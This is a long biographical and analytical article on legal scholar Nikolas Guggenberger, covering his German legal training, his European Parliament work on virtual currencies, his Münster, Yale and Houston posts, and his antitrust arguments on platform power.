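# Nikolas Guggenberger: Legal Career and Research, from Freiburg to Yale and Houston

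## Training in Freiburg and Stanford, and work in Brussels and Münster

Nikolas Guggenberger is a German-trained legal scholar who works on antitrust, privacy and the regulation of technology. He is an assistant professor at the University of Houston Law Center, known mainly for writing about the market power of online platforms and the terms under which they collect personal data. He came to that subject from financial regulation. Before moving to the United States in 2019, he worked on virtual currencies at the European Parliament and then taught information-technology law in Münster.

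### Legal training

The University of Houston Law Center's faculty page, *Nikolas Guggenberger*, lists his German qualifications as "J.D.-equivalent, Ph.D.", which leaves out most of how German lawyers qualify. Students in Germany take law as a first degree, starting after school and finishing four or five years later with the first state examination, most of which the federal state's justice authorities set and mark. They then complete the Referendariat, two years of paid practical training in courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and a law firm. This ends with a second state examination, and German graduates generally need both examinations to become judges, prosecutors or attorneys. The doctorate, or Dr. iur., is separate. It requires a dissertation, and many German lawyers write one without ever intending to teach.

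According to EUNIS's conference profile *Nikolas Guggenberger* (2017), Guggenberger "clerked" at the district court of Freiburg from 2010 to 2012 and received his Dr. iur. in 2014. Those two years at a court in his university town look much more like the Referendariat, the practical training between Germany's two state examinations, than an American clerkship, in which a graduate drafts opinions for one judge for a year or so. If so, he had passed the first examination by 2010, at about 24, and took the second around 2012. He also worked at Freiburg's law school as a teaching assistant and research associate.

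Sources differ slightly on where he studied. His US biography lists only Freiburg. A press release from the RWTÜV-Stiftung, the foundation that later paid for his post in Münster, and the author's note under an op-ed he wrote there also list the University of Konstanz. Both say he studied and took his doctorate at Freiburg and Konstanz, without specifying what he did at each. Since EUNIS and Houston both list Freiburg for the doctorate, he probably did part of his earlier studies at Konstanz.

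In addition to his German qualifications, he earned an LL.M. from Stanford Law School, a one-year master's degree that US law schools offer largely to lawyers trained abroad, and gained admission to the State Bar of California. He had the Stanford degree by the time he started in Münster in October 2016, aged 30.

### Brussels and the resolution on virtual currencies

From 2014 to 2016, Guggenberger advised Jakob von Weizsäcker, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, on banking and financial markets regulation and on monetary and economic policy. The best-documented product of those years is the Parliament's resolution of 26 May 2016 on virtual currencies, meaning Bitcoin and the several hundred schemes that followed it.

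The resolution began as an own-initiative report, a non-binding text that the Parliament produces without a legislative proposal from the European Commission. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the report and steers it through committee. Each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow" rapporteur, who follows the file, proposes amendments and negotiates the wording.

In The Politic's interview *Nikolas Guggenberger, New Executive Director of the Yale Information Society Project*, Guggenberger said four people worked on the text: von Weizsäcker, himself as lead staffer and two officials from the committee secretariat. He was unsure whether to add or subtract the shadow rapporteurs and their offices, since they were political opponents whose votes he needed. At best the two sides reached a compromise, he said, and "the worst outcome is they destroy your work". The team knew little about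 the technology, so it called in experts, some of them from the United States, for one large public hearing and several closed sessions. Asked whether this early interest showed that the European Parliament understood technology better than the US Congress, he said no. He attributed the interest to the soaring price of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which attracted financial lobbyists, who drew in the media and then the public.

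The economic committee held its public hearing on 25 January 2016, where, according to a European Parliament press release (2016), the experts advised that EU regulation should not go beyond preventing and fighting crime. Von Weizsäcker's *Draft report on virtual currencies* (2016) followed on 23 February. The Italian member Fulvio Martusciello tabled 17 amendments, listed in Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Fulvio MARTUSCIELLO related to 2016/2007(INI)*. One of them began the definition of virtual currencies by stating that no universally applicable definition existed, then used the European Banking Authority's, as the adopted text does. Parltrack's *Activities of Petr JEŽEK related to 2016/2007(INI)* lists 16 more from Ježek, a Czech shadow rapporteur. His version of the passage on cheaper payments qualified a possible €20 billion saving on remittances with "in the most optimistic estimate";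 the final, non-binding text has "in an optimistic estimate". The committee tabled its report on 3 May, and the plenary adopted it by 542 votes to 51, with 11 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Virtual currencies* (2016).

As adopted, the European Parliament's resolution (2016) supports distributed ledger technology but raises concerns about virtual currencies. A distributed ledger is a database that many computers hold in identical copies and update together with no central keeper; a blockchain is the version that stores entries in cryptographically linked blocks. Members thought the technology might push the cost of a cross-border transfer well below 1%, when remittances cost more than 7% on average. They were concerned about volatile prices, the lack of clear governance in a scheme like Bitcoin, its electricity use (an estimated gigawatt or more) and the potential for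 money laundering. But Bitcoin was worth only about €5 billion in total and had "not yet reached systemic dimensions", and members thought rules written too early might not suit a technology that was still changing.

So most of the requests concern watching and preparing. The Parliament asked the Commission to:

- set up a task force of technical and regulatory experts, which would also develop stress tests for any scheme that grew large enough to threaten financial stability;
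- analyse virtual currencies comprehensively and, if appropriate, revise EU payments law, with a view to more interoperability between services and possibly a universal, non-proprietary electronic wallet;
- write guidelines with the industry so that users receive correct, clear and complete information.

It also welcomed the Commission's plan to end the anonymity of currency exchange users by bringing the exchanges under the Anti-Money-Laundering Directive, provided a full impact assessment came first. It recommended that public agencies test ledgers for uses such as land registries and avoid locking themselves into proprietary systems.

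In the S&D Group's *Virtual currencies and Blockchain*, von Weizsäcker called the approach "precautionary monitoring instead of pre-emptive regulation". Agence Europe's headline on the vote (2016), that the Parliament saw no need to regulate for the present, slightly overstated this, because the Parliament did back one new rule, on exchanges. That was also the only rule that the experts' advice in January had left room for. The task force and the stress tests went further than that advice, though they didn't commit the EU to any regulation. It is impossible to say how much of this is Guggenberger's own thinking, because a staffer drafts in the member's name and the shadow rapporteurs worked on the text afterwards. But the interest in interoperability and the dislike of proprietary lock-in do return in his later work on platforms.

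### The junior professorship in Münster

Guggenberger left politics for the University of Münster, where he became junior professor of IT law. A junior professorship is a fixed-term post that lets a scholar teach and research independently soon after the doctorate, without first writing the Habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expected of a professor. Münster had created Germany's first junior professorship in IT law in 2012, and the RWTÜV-Stiftung paid for the post's renewal. The foundation grew out of a technical inspection association in Essen, one of the TÜV bodies that certify the safety of cars and machinery. Its chairman, Karl Friedrich Jakob, said that TÜV bodies had always looked after the technical security of information technology and that the legal side mattered just as much.

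The post was funded for six years, from October 2016 to September 2022, and Guggenberger held it for a little under half that time. It belonged to the chair of Thomas Hoeren, who headed the university's Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law (ITM). Guggenberger taught contract, consumer protection, copyright and information law. The institute's farewell notice, *Prof. Dr. Nikolas Guggenberger moves to Yale*, also lists seminars on cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence, though he told The Politic in 2019 that he had not yet published on AI. In November 2017 he helped organise a symposium on blockchain law for the foundation's tenth anniversary. In 2018 he contributed to a resolution on trademark law that the International League of Competition Law addressed to EU and national legislators, and he became a founding member of "Medien-Digital-Land NRW", an advisory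 board in North Rhine-Westphalia. He left in summer 2019 to run Yale Law School's Information Society Project.

### Blockchain and smart contracts

In his first talks as a junior professor, Guggenberger extended his Brussels work into private law. The university's page *JunProf.Dr. Nikolas Guggenberger* lists a talk on blockchain and the conclusion of contracts in Münster on 28 October 2016, and one on the Parliament's resolution in Speyer a week later. The Münster talk became a chapter, *The potential of blockchain technology for the conclusion of contracts* (2017), in a volume on digital content edited by Reiner Schulze, Dirk Staudenmayer and Sebastian Lohsse. In the same year he was one of twenty editors of a collection from Fraunhofer Verlag, alongside Hoeren, Julian Schütte, Gilbert Fridgen, Wolfgang Prinz, Thomas Rose and Nils Urbach. The University of Münster's *Junior Professorship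 for IT Law (Prof. Guggenberger)* lists 14 publications, including an article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a general law weekly, and one in *MultiMedia und Recht* with Leonid Guggenberger.

The most substantial of the blockchain works is *Chancen und Herausforderungen von DLT (Blockchain) in Mobilität und Logistik* (opportunities and challenges of distributed ledgers in mobility and logistics), a report for the federal transport ministry whose five lead authors were Fridgen, Guggenberger, Hoeren, Prinz and Urbach. They define a smart contract as program code written into a ledger, which every participant's computer can run or check. A charging point could use one to take payment from an electric car without an operator. The report covers this use as well as freight documents, ride sharing and platooning, in which trucks drive in close convoy.

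Smart contracts can shift the burden of going to court from the seller to the buyer. Ordinarily, a buyer who receives defective goods can withhold payment, and the seller has to sue for it. If code pays on delivery, the buyer has to sue to get the money back. The same happens if the contract was void from the start, or if a clause breaks the mandatory rules on standard terms in sections 307 to 309 of the German Civil Code, because the software carries out the clause anyway. The legal part of the report covers how parties conclude a contract through code, how mandatory law limits its content, how to unwind a performance that should not have happened, and how to build in access for arbitrators and courts. Guggenberger continued to address the subject after he left Germany. While he was at Yale, ZEVEDI, a German centre for research on digitalisation, interviewed him for its podcast. According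 to ZEVEDI's summary, automation disturbs balanced background rules of contract that people often do not know exist.

Data protection raises a similar conflict. EU law gives people a right to have personal data corrected or erased, while blockchains are attractive because nobody can alter their records unnoticed. In 2017 Guggenberger published a two-page article titled *Datenschutz durch Blockchain* ("data protection through blockchain"), with the subtitle "a great opportunity", but the ministry report lists data protection among the obstacles to adoption.

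The report is less frank about energy use than the Parliament's resolution was. Fridgen and colleagues write that the usual complaints about inefficiency and power consumption apply only to outdated systems. Yet in the same summary they name proof of work, the energy-intensive method by which computers on the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks agreed on new entries, as the most common method in use. They also plainly argue for state support, on the ground that German start-ups and researchers were ahead and the government should help them stay ahead.

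According to his Houston biography, Guggenberger has frequently advised government bodies and served as an expert witness on technology policy, financial markets regulation and media law. The list of experts invited to the Bundestag digital committee's blockchain hearing on 28 November 2018 includes his co-author Fridgen but not Guggenberger (*Liste der Sachverständigen*, 2018).

### The Network Enforcement Act

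His other German subject was the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, or NetzDG, which required large social networks to have a procedure for handling complaints about illegal posts. They had to remove "clearly" unlawful content within 24 hours of a report and other unlawful content within seven days. A network without a proper procedure risked a fine of up to €50 million. The Act defined "unlawful" by a list of criminal offences, from insult to sexual crimes. In practice, it was aimed at Facebook and Twitter.

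Guggenberger accepted the Act's purpose but rejected nearly everything else about it. His main argument in *How not to regulate social networks*, an op-ed that the University of Münster published in English the year after the Act took effect, is that the fines encourage networks to delete legal posts. A network can be fined for systematically leaving illegal posts up but not for systematically deleting legal ones, so a sensible company will design its procedure to delete when in doubt. He calls this asymmetry "toxic for free and open debate". Defenders of the Act often pointed out that networks would be fined only for systematic failures, not for a single missed post, but he replies that this does not remove the asymmetry.

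Users cannot correct it either. A user whose lawful post is removed would have to sue, and the network would cite its terms and conditions, which give it wide discretion over posts. Even if a court struck down those terms, the ruling would come long after anyone cared about the post. Guggenberger also objects that the Act gives a public task to private staff, who have a day or a week to decide questions that can take courts years. Finally, he argues that the Act breaches the German constitution and EU limits on the liability of companies that host other people's content.

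The case for the Act starts with the networks' record. *Das NetzDG* (2018), a German policy paper, says that the networks already had a duty to deal with unlawful content and had met it inadequately, that a task force changed nothing, and that the voluntary commitments they then made to avoid legislation brought no noticeable improvement. On this view, the Act merely enforced existing law. *Rechtsdurchsetzung im Internet Aufregung um das NetzDG*, a legal comment from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, explains that intermediaries were already responsible once they knew of illegal content, and that the Federal Court of Justice had worked out a procedure for complaints about blog posts and about reviews on the doctors' portal jameda.

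This considerably weakens the complaint about privatisation, since platforms were judging legality before 2017 and the courts had told them to. It weakens the argument from incentives less, because the court's procedure gives the post's author a chance to respond to the complaint before the host decides, and sets no 24-hour limit. Guggenberger's evidence is weak. He predicts over-deletion from the structure of the fines, but the op-ed contains no figures on how many lawful posts the networks removed.

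## Running Yale's Information Society Project and moving to Houston

The Information Society Project (ISP) is a centre at Yale Law School for research on law and new information technologies. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer known for his work on free speech, founded it in 1997 and still directs it. According to Stanford Law School's speaker biography *Jack Balkin*, he also directs Yale's Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression and its Knight Law and Media Program. Much of the ISP's daily work therefore falls to an executive director, a job Guggenberger started on 1 August 2019.

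Guggenberger's duties as executive director were presumably much like those of his successor, Chinmayi Arun, who has held the post since 2022. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a similar institute for research on the internet, Arun convenes the ISP's Law and Technology Lectures and its Ideas Lunches and leads its resident and affiliated fellows. Affiliated fellows usually have posts elsewhere.

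### Three years at Yale

Guggenberger was also a Clinical Lecturer in Law and a Research Scholar in Law at Yale. Neither title is a professorship, so he took a formally lower rank when he left Münster. But posts like these leave time to write and are a common route to a professorship at an American law school.

Guggenberger described the ISP's research in an interview with The Politic the day before he took over. Some of its scholars worked on content moderation, the decisions platforms make about which posts to remove or restrict. Others studied social media in the Global South, the regulation of autonomous weapons, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections) or legal doctrines that would preserve the First Amendment's protection of speech. Most were lawyers, but the scholars also included political scientists, communication scholars and journalists, and a group of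 international fellows came each year.

His own interests were more economic. He wanted to know what market structures the law should aim for online and how it could prevent monopoly where a few large firms lead the market. He also wanted to know how countries could coordinate their policies, because he thought national measures would probably have limited effect on their own. As an example of successful coordination, he cited the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. He said most jurisdictions in the Western Hemisphere follow its recommendations, but he was not sure that governments would find as much consensus in other fields.

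The Berkman Klein Center, where he was an affiliate, announced that he would oversee the ISP's Digital Public Sphere Project and continue his own research on the business models and market structures of online platforms. In *Moderating Monopolies* (2023), an article on platforms and public debate, Guggenberger uses Balkin's definition of the digital public sphere as a "space in which people express opinions and exchange ..." on what is going on in society.

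The project was already funded when he arrived. The Knight Foundation's *Strengthening democracy in the digital age* describes a $50 million investment in research on the internet and democracy. This includes $2 million for the ISP's "Project on Governing the Digital Public Sphere", evidently the same project. Neal (2019) reported the grants in the *Miami Herald* on 22 July, ten days before Guggenberger started. Yale's Thurman Arnold Project, which works on antitrust, received a grant from the same programme. Fiona Scott Morton, the Yale economist who set up the antitrust project, became a regular reader of Guggenberger's drafts.

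Much of the ISP's programming during his time there concerned the power of platforms over speech. On 13 January 2021, a week before Joe Biden took office, it and three partners held a panel on the future of Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. *Free Speech Project*, a notice on a mailing list for internet researchers, lists the partners as Future Tense, a Duke University centre on science and technology policy, and a programme at American University's law school. Guggenberger had come to the subject through Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which takes the opposite approach.

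Later in 2021 the ISP and New York University's Digital Interests Lab began a series of online discussions. *Governing Conversations* (2021) describes a plan for nine conversations on three themes, including platform governance. They would bring together junior and senior scholars, with no need for a paper or a link to the news. The Social Science Research Council's *Platform Governance* (2021) advertised an ISP session on 10 December, apparently part of the series, about whether transparency helps. According to the announcement, transparency was a necessary first step but might also help bad actors, compromise privacy or become a substitute for real policy change. A session on equity and accountability followed on 23 February 2022, according to *Governing Conversations // Platform Governance* (2022), a listing by TSPA, an association for content moderation and online safety workers.

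Yale Law School also published a series of white papers on the digital public sphere, edited by Adam Posluns and Elettra Bietti, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2022), an online directory. The papers discuss how new technology affects public discourse and how the law should change in response. The series very probably came out of the project Guggenberger oversaw, since they share a name.

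It is hard to tell how much of this he did himself. He ran the project, but other people edited its papers, and it is unclear whether he organised or spoke at the panel and the discussions. He did use the ISP's Writing Workshop, where scholars comment on each other's drafts, and he thanks its participants in the opening footnote of *Essential Platforms* (2020), an article on access to dominant platforms.

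### Houston

He left Yale in 2022, most likely in the summer. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (2021) still lists him as executive director; it is dated spring 2021 but cites bills introduced in Congress that June. In autumn 2022, the University of Houston Law Center's dean introduced him in the *Dean's Note* (2022) as one of four new faculty members. Arun took over the ISP the same year.

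Houston hired him as a tenure-track assistant professor. His title in Münster is also usually translated as "assistant professor", but that post was fixed-term. A tenure-track post leads to a review, usually after five to seven years, and a professor who passes it gets a permanent job.

Guggenberger joined the University of Houston in the first cohort of its Presidential Frontier Faculty, a hiring campaign that recruits across disciplines in areas the university links to federal priorities and social problems. Its Law Center has since used the campaign to hire Chinonso Anozie for a post in energy transition and climate change.

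Guggenberger also holds a courtesy appointment in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at the university's Cullen College of Engineering. This is a secondary affiliation, normally unpaid, that connects a professor with another department. He had it by April 2023, when he listed it in *Dispelling Myths* (2023), which shortens his 2021 article for an antitrust magazine.

He teaches antitrust, privacy and data protection, contracts, and law and technology, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Commitment to Teaching Excellence*, which introduces the staff of its Institute for Intellectual Property & Information Law. Neither these courses nor the titles of his main articles suggest that AI has become his chief subject, although the university's data science institute lists him under "ML / AI" (machine learning and artificial intelligence) and he told The Politic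 in 2019 that he was trying to "pivot a bit" towards AI.

The latest dated evidence of his position is the opening footnote of *The Platform-Property Paradox*, published in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* in spring 2026. It lists him as still an assistant professor with the engineering appointment and an affiliated fellow of the ISP. There is no sign of a promotion or a move since then, which is unsurprising because he only began his fifth year at Houston in autumn 2026.

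Guggenberger has also taught at the law schools of the University of Virginia and the University of São Paulo. Both visits came before autumn 2022, because the dean's introduction already mentions them. The Politic's 2019 biography mentions neither, so they may well date from his years at Yale, though a biography could easily omit short teaching visits.

### Readers and co-authors

Students edit most American law reviews, and most articles do not go through the anonymous expert review that scientific journals use. Authors instead send drafts to colleagues, present them at workshops and thank everyone in the opening footnote. Guggenberger's opening footnotes are a fair record of whose criticism he seeks. The table shows some of the people he thanks more than once across five articles, including the December 2024 draft of *Consent as Friction*, which is about privacy law.

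| Reader | *Essential Platforms* (2020 draft) | *Essential Facilities Doctrine* (2021) | *Moderating Monopolies* (2023) | *Consent as Friction* (2024 draft) | *Platform-Property Paradox* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Balkin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Przemysław Pałka | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Francesca Procaccini | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Daniel Markovits | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
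| Thomas Nachbar | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Fiona Scott Morton | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Anupam Chander | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Mark Lemley | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Amy Kapczynski | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Peter Salib | – | – | – | yes | yes |

Only Balkin appears in all five footnotes. Salib, a Houston colleague who works on public law, economics and AI, appears in the last two. So do Emily Berman, Darren Bush and Leah Fowler, who also teach at Houston. None of the four is in the footnote to *Moderating Monopolies*, though Guggenberger was at Houston when it came out. He had probably done most of the work on it at Yale.

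Guggenberger also relies on the work of several of these readers. *The Platform-Property Paradox* cites Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* and Kapczynski's *The Law of Informational Capitalism* on the role of law in creating digital markets, and a paper by Scott Morton and Michael Kades for the point that network effects need not benefit a single company. A good part of the advice therefore came from people who already shared some of his premises. But he also thanks James Grimmelmann, whose work he cites as a contrary view because Grimmelmann credits the internet's success to getting the boundaries of property right. The readers he thanks in the footnote did not necessarily agree with the article.

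He has also presented his drafts to more audiences over time. In the 2020 draft of *Essential Platforms*, he thanks the participants of two workshops. In *The Platform-Property Paradox*, he thanks those of twelve seminars, workshops and conferences, including events at Boston University, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina. A research award from the University of Houston supported that article.

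In a footnote to his 2021 article on essential facilities, Guggenberger discloses that he had consulted and contributed to opinions on antitrust, privacy and technology in Europe. Some of this work dealt with similar questions, and some was for organisations whose interests conflict with those of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. He does not name the clients. The article argues for giving competitors access to platforms like those the four companies run, so readers have reason to check its arguments carefully, though the disclosure is not evidence against them.

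Nikolas Guggenberger wrote all five articles in the table alone, including the final version of *Consent as Friction* (2025), which runs 69 pages in the *Boston College Law Review*. He worked with others more often in Germany, for instance on the transport ministry's blockchain report. Leonid Guggenberger, his co-author on a German article, is among the readers he thanks in *Moderating Monopolies* and *Consent as Friction*.

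The main exception among his American publications is *Market or Markets?*, a May 2024 paper on how Google's share of the search market changes when searches are divided by subject. According to the University of Houston Law Center, he wrote it with Desheng Hu, Jeffrey Gleason, Muhammad Abu Bakar Aziz, Alice Koeninger, Ronald E. Robertson and Christo Wilson. It appeared in the proceedings of a conference on the web and social media run by an association of AI researchers.

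## His position on platform power, and the objections to it

In four articles published between 2021 and 2026, Guggenberger argues that a few companies control access to customers and audiences online, and that the law should make them share it. He first tried to revive an old antitrust rule for this purpose. By 2026 he had turned to the laws on contracts, patents, privacy and hacking, which he thinks let platforms become monopolies.

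All four articles rely on network effects, the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Since n people can form n(n−1)/2 pairs, ten people can form 45 and a hundred can form 4,950. Counting larger groups too, a hundred people could form more than a nonillion (a one followed by thirty zeros). Hardly any of those groups will ever exist, and some estimates of a network's value rise much more slowly. In *The Platform-Property Paradox* (2026), Guggenberger cites a study that found the value of Facebook and of the Chinese company Tencent growing with the square of their number of users. But the study measured value by revenue, which records only what the companies earned. Network effects limit competition because a new network struggles to attract users when it has so few, and anyone who leaves an old one loses their contacts there.

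### The railroad precedent and the App Store

In the early twentieth century, the Terminal Railroad Association controlled every rail crossing of the Mississippi at St. Louis: two bridges and a ferry line. Railroads outside the association had to accept its terms, including arbitrary charges, or stop sending trains across. The government wanted to break up the association, but in 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the association to give competitors access on fair terms, and left the companies to agree on those terms under threat of a break-up. In *Essential Platforms* (2021), Guggenberger calls digital platforms "the railroads of the modern era" and proposes the same kind of remedy.

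Lawyers call this approach the essential facilities doctrine, though no US court relied on it by that name until 1977, in a case about a football stadium in Washington. The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which AT&T had refused to connect a competitor, MCI, to its local telephone networks. As Guggenberger sets it out in his other 2021 article, a competitor seeking access must show that:

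1. a monopolist controls the facility;
2. the competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor its use;
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Courts had begun to lose interest in such claims by the late 1980s under the influence of the Chicago School, lawyers and economists who generally trusted markets to correct themselves. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by denying rivals access to its network. It reasoned that the prospect of charging monopoly prices attracts business talent.

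Apple's App Store is a useful case for the test because Epic Games, the developer of *Fortnite*, sued Apple on this theory in August 2020. Monopoly control is the hardest condition to meet. According to Guggenberger's 2020 draft, users downloaded 31 billion apps from Apple's store in 2019 and 85 billion from Google's, although Apple's took about 65% of consumer spending. Apple controls the whole market if it is defined as apps for iPhones, but has a large competitor if it includes apps for all phones. Guggenberger argues that a developer who wants to reach everyone needs both stores, so neither is a substitute for the other. The judge in Epic's case instead defined the market as mobile game transactions, found in September 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple a monopolist, and rejected the essential facilities claim.

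It is easier to argue that a rival could not practically duplicate Apple's store. Writing the software for a store is cheap, but in 2020 a rival could not put its own store on an iPhone. It would have needed its own phone and operating system, and enough developers and users to make them worth having.

Whether Apple denied access is less clear. Epic let *Fortnite* players pay it directly, at a 20% discount, to avoid Apple's 30% commission, and Apple removed the game. A court could call that a dispute about price, although the railroads in St. Louis could also cross the river if they paid. Apple's exclusion of Microsoft's and Nvidia's game-streaming services looks more like a plain refusal of access.

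Apple already hosts many outside apps, which suggests that the feasibility condition is met. But the court that wrote the test later decided that this condition also covers legitimate business reasons, so Apple could argue that its rules protect users' security. Guggenberger doesn't think security justifies the rules.

The App Store could therefore meet three of the conditions and still fall outside the doctrine because of how a judge defines the market. This helps explain why he wants to expand the doctrine as well as revive it.

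His remedy has two stages and borrows from patent law, which rewards inventors with a temporary monopoly. At first, a platform may not discriminate against outside businesses or favour its own products. After a period long enough to reward its investment, it must let competing platforms connect to its network, at prices that regulators or courts limit. By then, he argues, new users join because everyone else is there, and the platform's further gains are a windfall that no longer rewards innovation. He would count the period from the moment the market "tips" towards one platform. The two sides could argue for years about when that happened, because a tipping point has no equivalent of a patent's filing date.

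Project DISCO's *Essential Facilities in Tech*, from a blog run by a trade association for technology companies, uses the railroad comparison to argue the opposite, that platforms are poor candidates for forced sharing. Bridges and power lines are expensive, need rights over a continuous strip of land and waste space if somebody builds them twice, whereas software is fairly cheap to copy. Guggenberger agrees that platforms need less physical investment but thinks this makes the remedy easier, since no river limits the number of parallel networks. They disagree about what a competitor would have to duplicate. A competitor can copy the code but not the users, and Guggenberger has the better argument wherever network effects are strong.

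### Whether forced access would work

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (2021) is his reply to the doctrine's critics. Their main economic objection is that a monopolist can earn only one monopoly profit, and can do so without excluding anyone.

Suppose users will pay $10 for an app that costs an outside developer $4 to supply. A platform with the only store can charge the developer $6 and collect the whole profit. If it shuts the developer out and sells its own version, it still makes $6 if that version also costs $4 to supply, but only $5 if it costs $5. So a platform should refuse access only when it can supply the app at least as well as the developer, and courts have no reason to interfere.

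Guggenberger calls this theorem "an exception turned rule". It fails, for example, when the outside app threatens the platform itself. Suppose the app also makes it easier to switch to another company's phone, at an expected cost to the platform of $3 per sale. Admitting the developer now brings in $3, compared with $5 from excluding it, so the platform does better with its own, more expensive version. The theorem also assumes that the platform can collect the full $6. In 2020 more than nine in ten apps in both big stores were free to download, so a commission on their download price would have brought in nothing.

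There is some evidence that platforms behave this way. The UK's competition authority concluded in 2020 that Facebook had reduced other services' access to its systems. Guggenberger links this to Facebook's treatment of the video app Vine and the messaging app MessageMe in 2013. Facebook generally gained from having outside developers, but it had reason to restrict any that might replace it. For roughly the same reason, he thinks a related theory fails in the long run, that a platform will welcome complementary products because they make its own more valuable.

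Another objection, which the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*, is that courts are bad at running an access scheme because they would have to set prices and technical terms and then supervise them for years. Guggenberger considers this worry exaggerated and points to St. Louis, where the Court made the companies negotiate. He also wants to change who bears the burden of proof and to spare judges from detailed price-setting. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since the second stage of his remedy requires somebody to decide what return a platform may earn.

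The US search case against Google offers some recent evidence. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had monopoly power in general search. In September 2025, the judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share with qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its results. A technical committee helps oversee the order, which both sides appealed in early 2026. In 2024, another court ordered Google to open its Play Store catalogue to competing app stores.

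So judges are willing to order access, and Mehta preferred it to a break-up, as Guggenberger does in *Essential Platforms*. But the search order will provide little evidence of whether judges can manage access well until competitors have used the data long enough to improve their results. Mehta ordered sharing as a remedy for Google's illegal exclusive contracts, so the order was not a victory for the essential facilities doctrine. Guggenberger would allow a claim for access even without other illegal conduct.

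Specialists had already disagreed about this distinction in *Essential Facilities* (2023), the Antitrust Chronicle issue that carried the short version of his article. One contributor argued that essential facilities make more sense as a remedy than as a separate ground of liability, which fairly describes what Mehta later did. Another, John Taladay, described interest in the doctrine as an "infection that has devoured the minds of the zombified".

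Thomas Nachbar, a regular reader of Guggenberger's drafts, is a more moderate critic. In *Platform Effects* (2021), he wants courts to examine particular business practices and separate the harms antitrust exists to prevent from wider calls to regulate platforms. The two disagree about more than doctrine, because Guggenberger's second stage applies to any platform that has held its monopoly for long enough, regardless of how it gained it.

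Critics also say that access rights entrench a monopoly, because a company that can use its rival's network has less reason to build one. Guggenberger thinks they misunderstand the remedy. The second stage is meant to end the monopoly, since people would no longer need to join the largest network to reach its users. The objection is stronger against the first stage, which leaves the platform in control and makes it treat those who depend on it better.

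### Content moderation as a problem of market power

In *Moderating Monopolies* (2023), Guggenberger extends the argument to speech. He writes that Meta, Google and Apple control the four bottlenecks in the digital public sphere: social media, video sharing, search and app stores. Any system for removing posts makes mistakes, but he argues that they matter more when one company's system covers 240 million American users. His example is Donald Trump, whom Facebook banned in 2021 "when Mark Zuckerberg wanted it—not earlier and not later". He adds that people who spread misinformation then have only one set of algorithms to target.

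Monopoly may also make the moderation itself worse. Facebook charges its users nothing, so it can't exploit them through price, but it can offer them a poorer service, including poorer moderation. Guggenberger cites press reports that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. This figure doesn't show that a company with more competitors would have removed more.

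This explains his impatience with reforms such as Facebook's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews decisions on posts and bans. He calls such reforms "the right answer to the wrong question", because better procedures leave the same company in charge and users with nowhere else to go. When he criticised Germany's Network Enforcement Act, he worried about which way platforms would err, but here he is more concerned with how much depends on each error.

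He thinks current antitrust law can't solve the problem. Courts judge harm mainly by its effect on consumers, especially on prices, but a market can be efficient without being pluralistic. Courts also intervene only at levels of concentration far above what he considers healthy for debate. And they require anticompetitive conduct, so a company that becomes a monopoly through a better product or luck breaks no law.

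He proposes three remedies. Platforms would have to open their programming interfaces, the connections through which software exchanges data, so that users of different services could communicate. Lawmakers would cut back the legal rights that let platforms exclude others. Antitrust law would recognise "no-fault" liability, which lets a court act against a lasting monopoly without proof of misconduct. It would also once again include the health of democratic institutions among its aims.

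The last of these is the most open to challenge. Economic harm is already hard to measure, and a judge who also had to weigh the health of public debate would have wide discretion over companies that publish speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. An interoperability rule probably carries less risk under that ruling, since it doesn't dictate what anyone publishes.

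It is also uncertain how much competition would improve moderation. Facebook and several other major platforms banned Trump in 2021, so separate companies can reach the same decision at almost the same time. Guggenberger calls his case for pluralism cautious and claims only that each bad decision would do less damage, not that decisions would improve.

In 2025, a federal court ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in its case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, a setback for Guggenberger's account of the market. The court found that Facebook, TikTok and YouTube had come to offer such similar features that Meta no longer had monopoly power. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Guggenberger thinks the ruling shows a flaw in the law, since a company can buy its rivals and escape liability because the market has changed by the time of trial. His complaint about timing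 is reasonable, but TikTok's success is also evidence that a newcomer can overcome network effects, and it fits poorly with his claim that the largest platforms have kept their dominance for 15 to 25 years.

### Property and the enclosure of networks

*The Platform-Property Paradox* moves the argument away from antitrust. Guggenberger begins with three things property does by letting owners exclude others. First, it makes owners bear the costs and enjoy the benefits of what they do, which economists call internalising externalities. A patent, for instance, lets an inventor collect some of the value that an invention has for other people. Second, it divides the world into modules, so that people can deal with one part without understanding the whole, as a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without knowing about fuel injection. Third, it protects liberty by giving people choices and making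 them less dependent on somebody else's permission.

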